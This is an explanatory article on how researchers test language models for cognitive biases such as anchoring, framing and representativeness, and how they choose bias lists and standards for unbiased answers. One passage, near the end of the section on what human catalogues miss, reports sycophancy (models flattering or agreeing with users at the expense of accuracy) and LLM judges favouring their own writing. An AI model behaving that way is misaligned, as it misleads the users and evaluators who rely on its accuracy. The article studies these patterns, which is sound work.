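# Measuring cognitive biases in AI-generated content

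## What cognitive bias means when the author is a machine

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning. Over half a century, psychologists have named close to two hundred such biases in people. In the past few years, researchers have looked for the same patterns in language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to prompts. The question matters in practice because many people now read model-written summaries of product reviews, news and medical notes, and some ask a model for an estimate or a decision. If irrelevant details change the model's choices, or if its summaries slant the source material, people who rely on it may make different decisions as a result.

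### Anchoring in people

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who introduced the idea of cognitive bias, described a demonstration of it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Each subject said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who got a 10 and 45% among those who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Psychologists call this pull towards an earlier number anchoring.

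A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so two groups that differ only in the number they saw should give about the same answers. Their answers differed, and we can detect this bias without knowing the true percentage. We do need to compare the groups, because a single person who saw 65 and answered 45 might have answered 45 anyway.

Statisticians use "bias" to mean something else, the gap between the average of an estimate and the true value. Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows both kinds of bias. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups' answers were far too low, and that shortfall is roughly bias in the statistician's sense. The difference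 between the groups is anchoring. Students multiplied the first few numbers, which gave a larger starting point in the descending order, and adjusted too little from there. A student who answered 1,000 for both orders would be far too low but would show no anchoring.

Social bias means unfair treatment or portrayal of people because of the group they belong to, so testing for it requires a standard of fairness rather than the standard of sound reasoning used for cognitive bias. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) complained that most audits of algorithms look for social bias, and called for equal attention to cognitive bias. The two can overlap. Talboy and Fuller described a shy, helpful man named Steve to three chatbots and asked which of five jobs he was likely to hold. All three chose librarian. Talboy and Fuller scored this as a cognitive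 bias, judging probability by resemblance, though the resemblance is to a social stereotype. They took the unbiased answer to be that all five jobs are equally likely, which is a doubtful standard because the description is some evidence and some jobs employ far more people than others.

The term "cognitive bias" can be applied to a machine without assuming that it thinks as people do. Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, prefer the word "patterns" for models because their mechanisms obviously differ from those of people. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, defines bias without reference to psychology, as sensitivity to a feature of the prompt that is irrelevant to the choice. By that definition, a model can be biased in a direction that no theory of human judgement predicts, and this happened when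 Kraishan tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 decision scenarios covering six biases. Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. The framing effect, which in people means choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently, was reliably reversed. The models were still biased, because the wording affected their choices, but the bias was not human-like.

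### How a model could pick up human biases

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the longest stage, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well what comes next in a huge body of mostly human writing. GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in much of the early research on bias, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of billions of words. Developers then usually train the model further on example requests with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. Many also have people compare pairs of answers, train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer,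 and push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Human bias could enter at each of these stages. If people tend to make estimates close to a figure they have just read, their writing will show this pattern, and a model that predicts such writing well will reproduce it. Instruction data often contain replies written by people, including any errors in their reasoning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that raters' biases become part of the reward model, and that the language model can then repeat or even amplify them. Some biases may not come from people at all. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, points to the architecture of most current models, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. This can make the order of the material matter regardless of the training text.

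In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage of training matters most. They trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds, and scored the results on 32 biases. The scores clustered by pretrained model rather than by instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

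Later training also affected the models' biases. Itzhak and colleagues tested for belief bias, which is judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a bias in the same direction as humans, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent tendency that fine-tuning brings out. That fits their data, but the models are small by current standards and the swap varied only the instruction data. It is still unclear how much human raters contribute to the biases of a commercial chatbot.

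### Answers, texts and readers

"Bias in AI-generated content" can refer to a model's answers, the text it writes, or that text's effect on readers. The literature often conflates these three meanings. A product review can illustrate the differences between them.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reprint a customer's review of a Samsung tablet. The reviewer calls it fun and useful for the price, likes the wallpapers and apps, and finds it light, attractive and sometimes very fast. The reviewer also says that the 8 GB of storage is barely enough and that the connection drops from time to time, but adds, "I still really enjoy it most of the time". In the last paragraph, the reviewer is disappointed and is returning the tablet. GPT-3.5-turbo's four-sentence summary keeps the return and the complaints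 about storage, connection and battery. It gives the customisation and apps half a sentence and omits the price, the speed, the lightness and the continuing enjoyment.

The model's answers are biased when something that should not matter shifts its own choices or estimates. To check for this, a tester would ask the model for a judgement rather than a summary, such as a fair price for the tablet. The tester would use two prompts with the same review, first asking in one whether the tablet is worth more than $50 and in the other whether it is worth more than $500. This paired test is a written version of the wheel of fortune experiment, and the difference between the model's two estimates would show how strongly it anchors.

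Distortion in the text is a difference in tone, emphasis or scope between generated text and the material it reports. Here the tester compares the summary with the review. Alessa and colleagues had another model classify the tone of each, and it labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The neutral label is debatable, given how the review ends. It is easier to agree that the summary omits the review's praise, since anyone can check.

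The effect on the reader is a change in what people believe or choose because they read the generated text. For example, the original review would give a shopper who wants something light and cheap for streaming films several reasons to buy, but the summary omits nearly all of them. Comparing the texts can't show whether real shoppers would then decide not to buy, so measuring this effect requires studying shoppers.

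Any of these can occur without the others. A model whose price estimates shift with the anchor may still summarise the review faithfully, because a request for a summary contains no anchor, and a model whose estimates stay steady may still drop the praise when limited to four sentences. A distorted summary can also leave a reader's choice unchanged. A shopper who needs a lot of storage will reject this tablet after reading either the review or the summary, since both mention the problem with the 8 GB.

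Faithful text can also change a reader's choice. The review opens with praise and mentions the return only at the end. A hurried shopper who reads just the first paragraph will come away with a good impression, whereas an accurate summary, short enough to finish, would put the same shopper off, probably for the better. So even a measured effect on readers does not count as harm until someone specifies what the reader should have concluded.

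A model's anchoring score alone is not evidence that its summaries are slanted, nor does a count of slanted summaries show that readers made worse purchases. Researchers have to measure both the bias and its supposed effect, then show that the two are linked. The first version of a study by Alessa and colleagues measured only the text and openly assumed an effect on readers. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), tested that assumption on people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes of framing, so these figures do not apply to ordinary summaries.

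### From single vignettes to millions of answers

Early tests mostly examined models' answers to questions, many of them taken directly from psychology. A popular one was the Linda problem, also from Tversky and Kahneman. People are told that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. Most choose the second option, even though it cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An informal test on GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, had an immediate problem because the models' answers depended only on which option came first.

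Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, worked mainly with computer code, where a solution either passes its tests or fails. Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, solved 32.9% of a standard set of problems. When Jones and Steinhardt put an irrelevant function above each problem, the rate dropped to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line in that function, and Codex usually copied the line into its answer. They based this test on the framing effect, although adding unrelated code is much cruder than changing the wording. They also found that GPT-3 shifted its predictions towards anchors.

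A few months later, Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested that model on twelve classic vignettes. It answered six correctly, and its six mistakes were ones that people make, including the one on the Linda problem. Its answers to altered vignettes make this result less convincing. One well-known puzzle asks which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 picked the right cards in the usual order but a wrong pair when Binz and Schulz listed the cards differently. Another puzzle states that 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. When asked how probable it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. Binz and Schulz warned that the famous versions were probably in the model's training text, so a human-like answer may only be a memorized one. In a separate set of choices between gambles, GPT-3 showed three of six biases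 that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, including framing.

Results from this period often conflict. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports no anchoring in GPT-3, although Jones and Steinhardt had found it there. Talboy and Fuller gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard one prompt per task in March 2023, then repeated the exercise in August and added GPT-4. In March, ChatGPT-3.5 correctly calculated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, but in August it got the same question wrong. Bard showed a framing effect in March but not in August.

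Their anchoring test has a deeper problem because it used only one anchor. They asked three chatbots whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than 95. All three gave faulty answers (the true figure is 100%), but wrong answers cannot show anchoring without results from a different anchor for comparison.

Larger test sets replaced the single prompts. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases. A language model filled in each pair five times for each of 200 management scenarios, which produced 30,000 tests. All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models tested. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models on eight biases, and between 17.8% and 57.3% of instances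 were consistent with the bias under test. Researchers started measuring the effects on readers much later and on a far smaller scale. UC San Diego reported that the purchase experiment, which had 70 participants, was to the researchers' knowledge the first to measure how biases introduced by a model change people's decisions.

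## Choosing which biases to test

Researchers who test a language model for cognitive bias usually pick between a handful and a few dozen biases from a catalogue of almost two hundred. The choice matters because a model that lacks the chosen biases can score well even if it has others. Most of the lists also derive from a single Wikipedia page, so they are less independent than they look and share some of that page's faults.

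### The catalogues

Volunteers write Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases, and researchers do not vet it. Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues (2018) started from this list in *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization* because it was by far the longest they could find. It had 176 entries when they used it in November 2017.

The Cognitive Bias Codex is a poster of Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases. According to TeachThought's *The Cognitive Biases List*, the designer John Manoogian III arranged the entries under categories devised by the writer Buster Benson. The categories are based on four problems: too much information, not enough meaning, the need to act fast, and deciding what to remember. The poster's data file, in jm3's *Cognitive Bias Codex*, has 189 entries but 188 different names, because negativity bias appears under two headings. The file gives no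 definitions and cites no studies, so a bias only had to be on Wikipedia to be included.

Dimara and colleagues did ask for evidence. For each entry on Wikipedia's list, they looked for one peer-reviewed paper that had tested the bias on people or described such a test in detail. They found nothing for 21 entries and dropped them. They also found 13 duplicates, added three biases from the research literature, and ended up with 154. (The counts in the paper don't quite reconcile. Taking 21 and 13 from 176 leaves 142, but the paper gives 151 before the three additions.)

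They then sorted the biases by what people were doing in the experiment, since psychologists do not agree on what causes most of them. There are 33 biases in estimation, 33 in decisions, 11 in assessing hypotheses, 12 in explaining causes, 39 in recall, 21 in reporting opinions and 5 others. Sorting by task helps an auditor, who usually knows what task a model performs but not how it works inside. If a model forecasts costs, the estimation biases are the obvious place to start. The recall group is the largest, but it includes childhood amnesia and the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon, which have no clear equivalent in a language model. Wikipedia's editors have since reorganised their list around these tasks.

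Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, kept only 20 biases, four for each of five stages: how information is presented, how people interpret it, what value they attach to things, what they recall and what they decide. They looked for biases that were well supported by evidence and relevant to the design of AI systems, though they give no measure of either. Much of their interest was in AI that understands its users' biases, so a bias's inclusion in the list is not evidence that models have it. For example, they include the decoy effect, where adding a clearly worse option changes which of two others people prefer, and ask whether an AI system could learn to place decoys or spot them.

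### Faults in the lists

The Codex lists some biases more than once under different names, so its number of entries overstates the number of biases. Dimara and colleagues' table of alternative names treats the Forer effect, the Barnum effect and subjective validation as one bias, the readiness to accept a vague description as an accurate description of oneself. The Codex has a separate entry for each. It also has three entries for persisting with something that is failing: sunk cost fallacy, irrational escalation and escalation of commitment. A test set that included all three would count the same bias three times in its average.

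Some overlap remains even in the more careful list, because Dimara and colleagues listed similar biases separately when researchers treat them as different. Their short descriptions of actor-observer asymmetry and the fundamental attribution error are identical. In both, people attribute others' failures to personality and their own to circumstances.

The Codex also includes entries that are not biases. For example, Occam's razor is advice to prefer simpler explanations, and the "magic number 7±2" is a rough limit on how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

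Weak evidence for some listed biases is a harder problem than duplication. Dimara and colleagues required only one published study to include a bias, and they did not examine the study's design, statistics or effect size. They added the ballot names bias largely because of a single analysis of 5,000 candidates in London's 2010 local elections. They say earlier studies of whether a candidate's place on the ballot paper affects the vote had been inconclusive. The evidence is also mixed for risk compensation, which means behaving more riskily once a safety measure is in place. Malberg and colleagues cite a review that found it in some settings and not in others, but they still include it in their test set. It also appears in Dimara and colleagues' taxonomy and twice in the Codex, the second time as the Peltzman effect.

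An auditor who wants to claim that a model shares a human bias needs an effect that people reliably show, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the model with. If the claim is only that irrelevant details sway the model, evidence from the model is enough. Even then, a well-replicated human effect is useful because it comes with a tested experimental design and a prediction about which way the answers should shift.

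### Reducing many biases to a few beliefs

Merging synonyms shortens the list a little. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose a much larger merger. They argue that psychologists have missed what many biases have in common by studying them separately. On their account, a person starts with a basic belief and handles information in ways that fit it, which is roughly what psychologists call confirmation bias. Different starting beliefs would produce what look like different biases.

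The examples in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* include the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how things turned out). The blogger phil lists the six proposed beliefs in *Mother of all Bias Models*. Two are that oneself and one's group are guides to what is normal, and two are that oneself and one's group are good. The others are that one sees the world correctly and that people's characteristics, rather than their circumstances, determine what happens to them. For instance, someone who takes their own experience as normal will notice the people who agree with them and conclude that most people do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

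If this is right, a test list could be much shorter, because a few measurements should predict the individual biases. Instead of testing self-serving bias, in-group bias and the fundamental attribution error separately, an auditor would measure which of the six beliefs a model acts on and how strongly it favours information that fits a belief.

This may not work for language models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Malberg and colleagues gave GPT-4o 0.59 for self-serving bias but 0.00 for both in-group bias and confirmation bias. A single underlying tendency should not produce such different scores unless the model holds only some of the beliefs or the tests are too different to compare. The meaning of "I" and "my group" is also unclear for a model. Malberg and colleagues had to supply meanings by telling the model that it had failed or completed a task, or that it belonged to the same group as one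 of two candidates for a reward. A model that favours its assigned group may therefore only be playing the role it was given.

The proposal also doesn't cover many of the catalogued biases. Oeberst and Imhoff apply it to 17, and anchoring does not obviously fit, because a number from a wheel of fortune can shift people's estimates about the United Nations even though they don't believe the wheel is informative. For now, the proposal is a good reason to report the self- and group-related biases together, so that readers do not mistake five related scores for five separate findings, but it is too early to drop the individual tests.

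### How researchers have chosen

Malberg and colleagues wanted the biases most relevant to managers. In March 2024, they searched Google Scholar for each of the 188 names in the Codex along with "decision" or "decision-making", and counted only publications with "management" or "managerial" in the title. They took the 30 names with the most results and then replaced five. They replaced prejudice, the placebo effect and essentialism because they could not see how to test them in a language model. The other two were selective perception, which was too similar to confirmation bias, and the Codex's second copy of negativity bias.

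This rule is easy to repeat, and Malberg and colleagues published the whole ranking with a reason for each exclusion. But the ranking partly reflects how common each word is. "Anchoring" had 9,750 results and "framing effect" only 451, although both biases are about equally famous in psychology. The search would have missed any paper that wrote only "framing". Conservatism came second with 10,600 results. In the Codex it means changing one's beliefs too little in response to new evidence, but the word is also common in accounting and politics. Malberg and colleagues acknowledge that mentions may not be a perfectly reliable measure of relevance.

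Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists and chose biases by judgement. They excluded biases that are special cases of a broader mechanism, biases that researchers have not robustly replicated, and biases whose causes have no counterpart in a language model. They chose eight of the rest, looking for biases that are common in high-stakes decisions and cover different abilities, such as estimating a quantity, working out a cause or reading someone's intentions. These criteria are better than counting mentions because they address the faults in the catalogues, but they are harder to check because the paper's account of the selection does not list the rejected biases or the criterion each one failed.

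Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, first made their own classification, with four families (judgement, information processing, social beliefs, and response habits) divided into 11 categories. They then chose one existing dataset to represent each family. That saved them from writing new tests, but much of what they measured depended on which datasets were available. The social family uses BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a story is ambiguous. This is closer to social bias than to cognitive bias. The judgement family uses Malberg and colleagues' tests. Huang and colleagues say that these cover base-rate neglect, which is ignoring how common something is in general, but none of the 30 biases in those tests has that name.

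Itzhak and colleagues also reused all 30 biases and added two of their own, so one Google Scholar search has influenced which biases at least three studies tested. When those studies agree about which biases matter, it is mostly because they started from the same list.

The table compares the Codex, Dimara and colleagues' taxonomy, BIASeD and the two test sets whose compilers chose individual biases. Different names for the same bias count as a match. The last two rows give only examples, because each of the two long catalogues has many entries that appear nowhere else.

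| Bias | Codex | Dimara and colleagues | Gulati and colleagues | Malberg and colleagues | Knipper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Framing effect | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Availability | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Confirmation bias | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Fundamental attribution error | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Loss aversion | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
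| Halo effect | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Hyperbolic discounting | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Social desirability bias | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Status quo bias | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Representativeness | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Interpretation bias | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Risk aversion | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Naive allocation | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Take-the-best heuristic | – | – | yes | – | – |
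| Compromise effect | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Occam's razor | yes | – | – | – | – |

Only anchoring and the framing effect are on all five lists. The catalogues surprisingly omit representativeness (judging probability by resemblance), which was one of Tversky and Kahneman's three original heuristics. The Codex lists errors that representativeness is supposed to explain, such as the conjunction fallacy (rating "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller"), but not the heuristic itself.

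Matching the names takes some judgement. Knipper and colleagues' "overattribution" is easy to match to the fundamental attribution error, but their "prospect theory bias" is harder to place. They define it as treating a possible loss as more significant than an equal gain, which is loss aversion. But their example offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble worth 150 on average, with a 20% chance of losing 50. Someone who dislikes uncertainty of any kind would also take the 100 coins, and BIASed would call that risk aversion. Two audits could therefore report on "loss aversion" and measure different things.

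### What the human catalogues miss

Psychologists built these catalogues from experiments on people, so they will not include a bias that mainly affects language models. The best-documented example is a preference for the first option. Huang and colleagues gave three models multiple-choice opinion questions, and the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give about 37%. People may show a similar preference on ballot papers, but the Codex has no entry for it.

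Other examples come from LLM judges, which are language models that label or score writing, often by other models. These judges can favour longer answers regardless of quality, and can favour their own writing. The catalogues don't include the bias towards longer answers. They do list an "egocentric bias", but it means overestimating one's share of a joint achievement, so an auditor who searched for that name to study self-preference would find the wrong experiment. The catalogues also omit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The most similar human biases are probably social desirability bias and the bandwagon effect, but Huang and colleagues trace sycophancy to the stage of training in which developers reward answers that people prefer.

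Huang and colleagues call preferences about position and length "evaluation biases" and separate them from cognitive biases, which they think can be scored more objectively. But their test for the information-processing family of cognitive biases itself measures position preference, because it checks whether a model's choice changes when the same two options appear in the opposite order. The choice changed in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B.

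Auditors have to measure position preference even if it doesn't interest them, because it can hide other biases. A model that always picks the first option will give the same answer with and without an anchor, so it will appear immune to anchoring. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests to stop position from distorting the averages, but their bias scores do not show how strongly each model preferred certain positions.

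The catalogues also describe each bias as running in one direction, so a tester who relied on them could have missed the reversed framing effect that Kraishan found.

### A selection procedure

The faults above suggest an order of work. Suppose an online shop wants to audit an assistant that recommends one of several tablets to a customer.

1. Write down the task, and whether the audit concerns the model's answers, the text it writes or the effect on readers. A bias matters only where it can occur. The assistant chooses between products, so Dimara and colleagues' 33 decision biases are a better start than a ready-made test set. They include the decoy effect (under the name "attraction effect"), which is an obvious risk when a shop displays several similar tablets. Neither Malberg and colleagues nor Knipper and colleagues tested for it.

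2. Add the biases known from models. The assistant might prefer the first tablet in the list or the one with the longest description, and no human catalogue would have suggested checking.

3. Compare the experiments behind the entries, and merge any that the same test would measure. Names are a poor guide, since one bias can have three names and one name can cover two biases.

4. Look for evidence beyond the first study, and note whether it comes from people or from models. One positive result may be a fluke, and evidence about people does not show that a model has the same weakness.

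5. Remove biases that cannot arise in the task. The endowment effect is the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay to get it, and the assistant does not own any tablets. A tester could tell it to imagine that it did, but the result would say little about its recommendations.

6. Rank what remains by the harm it could do to customers, which needs a method of its own, and keep only as many biases as the budget can test properly. A count of publications reflects what has interested researchers, and that may have little to do with what would cost a customer money.

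7. Publish the final list before running any tests, together with the rejected biases and the reasons. Otherwise the shop could quietly drop the biases on which its assistant did badly, and nobody reading the audit would be able to tell.

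## Deciding what counts as an unbiased answer

Testers need a standard for each bias, meaning a rule for which answer, or which relation between two answers, counts as unbiased. They can compute the correct answer, check that two equivalent prompts get the same answer, or compare a generated text with its source. Under a poor standard, sensible answers count as biased, and some published test items have this flaw.

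### Correct answers, consistent answers and faithful texts

Some questions have a correct answer that follows from the numbers in the prompt. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90 in 1,080 chance of being ill, or 8.33%. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used problems with these rates, then raised the base rate from 1% to 10% and 30%, for which the correct answers are 50% and 79.41%. A model that neglected the base rate would give much the same answer each time.

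This standard suits base-rate neglect and other errors in probability, but tidy problems may be too easy. When Jhang asked for a single number, the models were almost exactly right. In a later pilot that presented the problems as stories, the small model Qwen3-8B missed by about 30 percentage points on average, though on only four problems. The standard can't be applied to questions with no correct answer, such as which of two good tablets a shopper should prefer.

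Consistency between prompts is the natural standard for anchoring, framing and the order of options, because the tester only has to know that the difference between the prompts should not matter. Probability theory also limits how the answers to different questions can relate. One of Jhang's items describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The right number is unknown, but, as in the Linda problem, it cannot be higher than the probability that he drives a long-haul truck.

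Consistent answers can still be wrong. Another set of Jhang's problems gives the success rates of two groups in one version and their failure rates in the other, and both versions ask for the overall chance of success. If the correct answer is 43%, a model that answers 60% both times shows no framing effect, but it is much less accurate than a model that answers 41% and 45%, which shows a small one. A model that neglects base rates in both versions can likewise pass a consistency test. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that confident models can resist anchors even when they are wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

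A tester can check a summary by comparing it with the source text. There is no single correct summary of the Samsung tablet review, but comparing any summary with the review can reveal omissions, changes of tone and claims that go further than the source. This method misses any bias already in the source, because a faithful summary of a slanted review will also be slanted. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two gambles, which has no source text.

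### Clothing as evidence

Knipper and colleagues classify each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, regardless of whether it is correct. The classification therefore depends on what the item writer thinks should not affect the answer. Their example of representativeness bias involves two people, an electrician and a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues say that anyone who picks the second person as the therapist is biased, because both are equally likely to be the therapist.

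They were equally likely before we saw the clothes. Bayes' rule tells us how to update that probability. For illustration, suppose that 50% of therapists wear dress clothes to work and 1% wear overalls, while 10% of electricians wear dress clothes and 30% wear overalls. There are two possibilities:

- If the person in dress clothes is the therapist, the chance of seeing these outfits is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
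- If the person in overalls is the therapist, the chance is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Since both possibilities started out equally likely, the probability that the person in dress clothes is the therapist is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.001), or about 99%. The probability can be well above 50% even with less extreme figures. For example, it is 73% if 40% of therapists wear dress clothes and 10% wear overalls, compared with 30% and 20% of electricians. It stays at 50% only if the clothes favour neither possibility, for example because both professions dress alike.

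Knipper and colleagues reprint a test item that asks whether the casually dressed Benjamin or the formally dressed James is more likely to be a photographer, or whether it could be either. Google's Gemma 2-9B picked Benjamin. According to its response, clothes do not settle the matter, but his tattoos and baggy designer shirt are more common in creative fields. Knipper and colleagues call this irrational and count "It could be either" as the correct answer. That answer is true of any two people who might be photographers, and it does not address which of them is more likely. A shirt is weak evidence, but weak evidence is enough to make one person more likely than the other. Models did particularly badly on representativeness in this study, and this standard for a correct answer may be part of the reason.

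A test item about resemblance needs a base rate that conflicts with the resemblance. Suppose that a room contains 95 electricians and 5 therapists, and someone in dress clothes walks out. If half of therapists and a tenth of electricians wear dress clothes, we would expect 2.5 therapists and 9.5 electricians in the room to be wearing them. The probability that the person is a therapist is therefore 2.5 / 12, or about 21%. A model that answered "therapist" would be letting resemblance override the base rate, the error that Tversky and Kahneman described.

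One might still object to an assistant guessing people's jobs from their clothes, but that concern is about fairness and belongs in a test for social bias.

### The sure 100 coins

Knipper and colleagues' coin game offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins, so Knipper and colleagues count taking the sure 100 as biased.

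This assumes that a rational player always maximises the expected number of coins. Under economists' usual theory of rational choice, people need only maximise expected utility, where utility is how much an outcome is worth to them. An extra coin may be worth less to someone who already has many, and anyone who values coins this way will sometimes accept a lower average in return for certainty. This is ordinary risk aversion, which is also why people buy insurance.

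A common textbook assumption is that a player's utility is the logarithm of the number of coins owned. If such a player starts with 60 coins, the sure option leads to 160. The gamble leads to 260 or 10, with an expected utility of 0.8 × ln 260 + 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 4.91, which is the logarithm of about 136. The gamble is therefore only as good as owning about 136 coins for certain, so taking the sure 160 is rational. If the same player starts with 1,000 coins, the gamble is as good as owning 1,145 and the sure option gives 1,100, so the player should gamble. The preference changes at a starting total of about 81 coins. The item doesn't include the starting total, so a single answer cannot show that the player is irrational.

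A second version of the game could separate loss aversion from risk aversion. It would charge the player 50 coins at the start, then offer a choice between 150 coins for certain and an 80% chance of 250 coins, otherwise nothing. The player ends up with the same amounts as in the original, but neither option involves a loss. Someone who takes the sure sum in the original but gambles in the new version is responding to how the outcomes are described, because risk aversion about the final amounts would lead to the same choice in both.

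### When an anchor or frame carries information

People seldom mention numbers for no reason. If a seller lists a house at $500,000, a buyer who knows little about the area should probably raise a low estimate, because asking prices are related to what houses are worth. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune worked well in an experiment because subjects could see that the number it landed on had nothing to do with the question. A prompt usually doesn't show where a number came from, so a model could reasonably treat it as something the user included for a reason.

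The results in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) fit this explanation. Bose tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B with an anchoring index, which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. The median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, compared with about 0.49 in people. Bose points out that following the anchor may be rational when it is the only information available. In that case, a high index would show only that the model had no other information to use.

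Jhang used a better design for telling a bias from the use of evidence. Each model saw the same numbers in two settings, once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang's index is

[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

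If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. A model that answers 330 and 280 scores 0.16 / 0.81, or about 0.2. A high score is defensible when the anchors come from a reliable source, but not when they are random. With random anchors, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.039 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.946. Qwen3-8B's answers therefore followed numbers labeled as random in the prompt, which is hard to justify as a sensible use of evidence.

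Jhang treated defaults the same way. Models judged which of two everyday options was better for someone, after reading either that one option was a randomly set default or that an independent adviser had recommended it. For several of the models, the random default had little effect and the advice had a large one. A test that called one option "the default" without saying how it was set would have mixed the two effects, since people often choose defaults because they think someone has recommended them.

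Wording can carry information too. A friend who mentions a surgeon's death rate rather than the success rate may be giving a warning. In Knipper and colleagues' framing item, one of two equally qualified surgeons has an 11% mortality rate and the other has an 83% success rate. They count choosing the second as biased because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive, which is more than 83%. But a patient can survive an operation that fails. If 5% of the second surgeon's patients die and another 12% survive without being cured, that surgeon has an 83% success rate and a lower death rate than the first. The item would be sound if both figures measured survival.

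### The dispute over rationality

Psychologists disagreed about how to judge human reasoning long before anyone tested a language model. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) summarises this dispute, which some call the Great Rationality Debate. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition, which Tversky and Kahneman founded, compare people's judgements with logic, probability theory and expected utility, and treat systematic departures as errors. Theorists of bounded rationality ask instead how well someone can do with limited time and information. Two of them, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, argue that a heuristic (a mental shortcut) can be rational if it works well where people use it.

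Gigerenzer also thinks that many alleged biases depend on norms that are too narrow. A shortcut that ignores some information can predict better than a more thorough method, which may fit chance patterns in a small sample. Erring mostly in one direction can also be justified when the opposite error does more harm. For example, a smoke alarm that often goes off for burnt toast is better than one that sometimes misses a fire.

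The tutorial *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* (2026) makes similar complaints about research on language models, saying that studies often confuse effects with biases and overlook how the effects can be useful.

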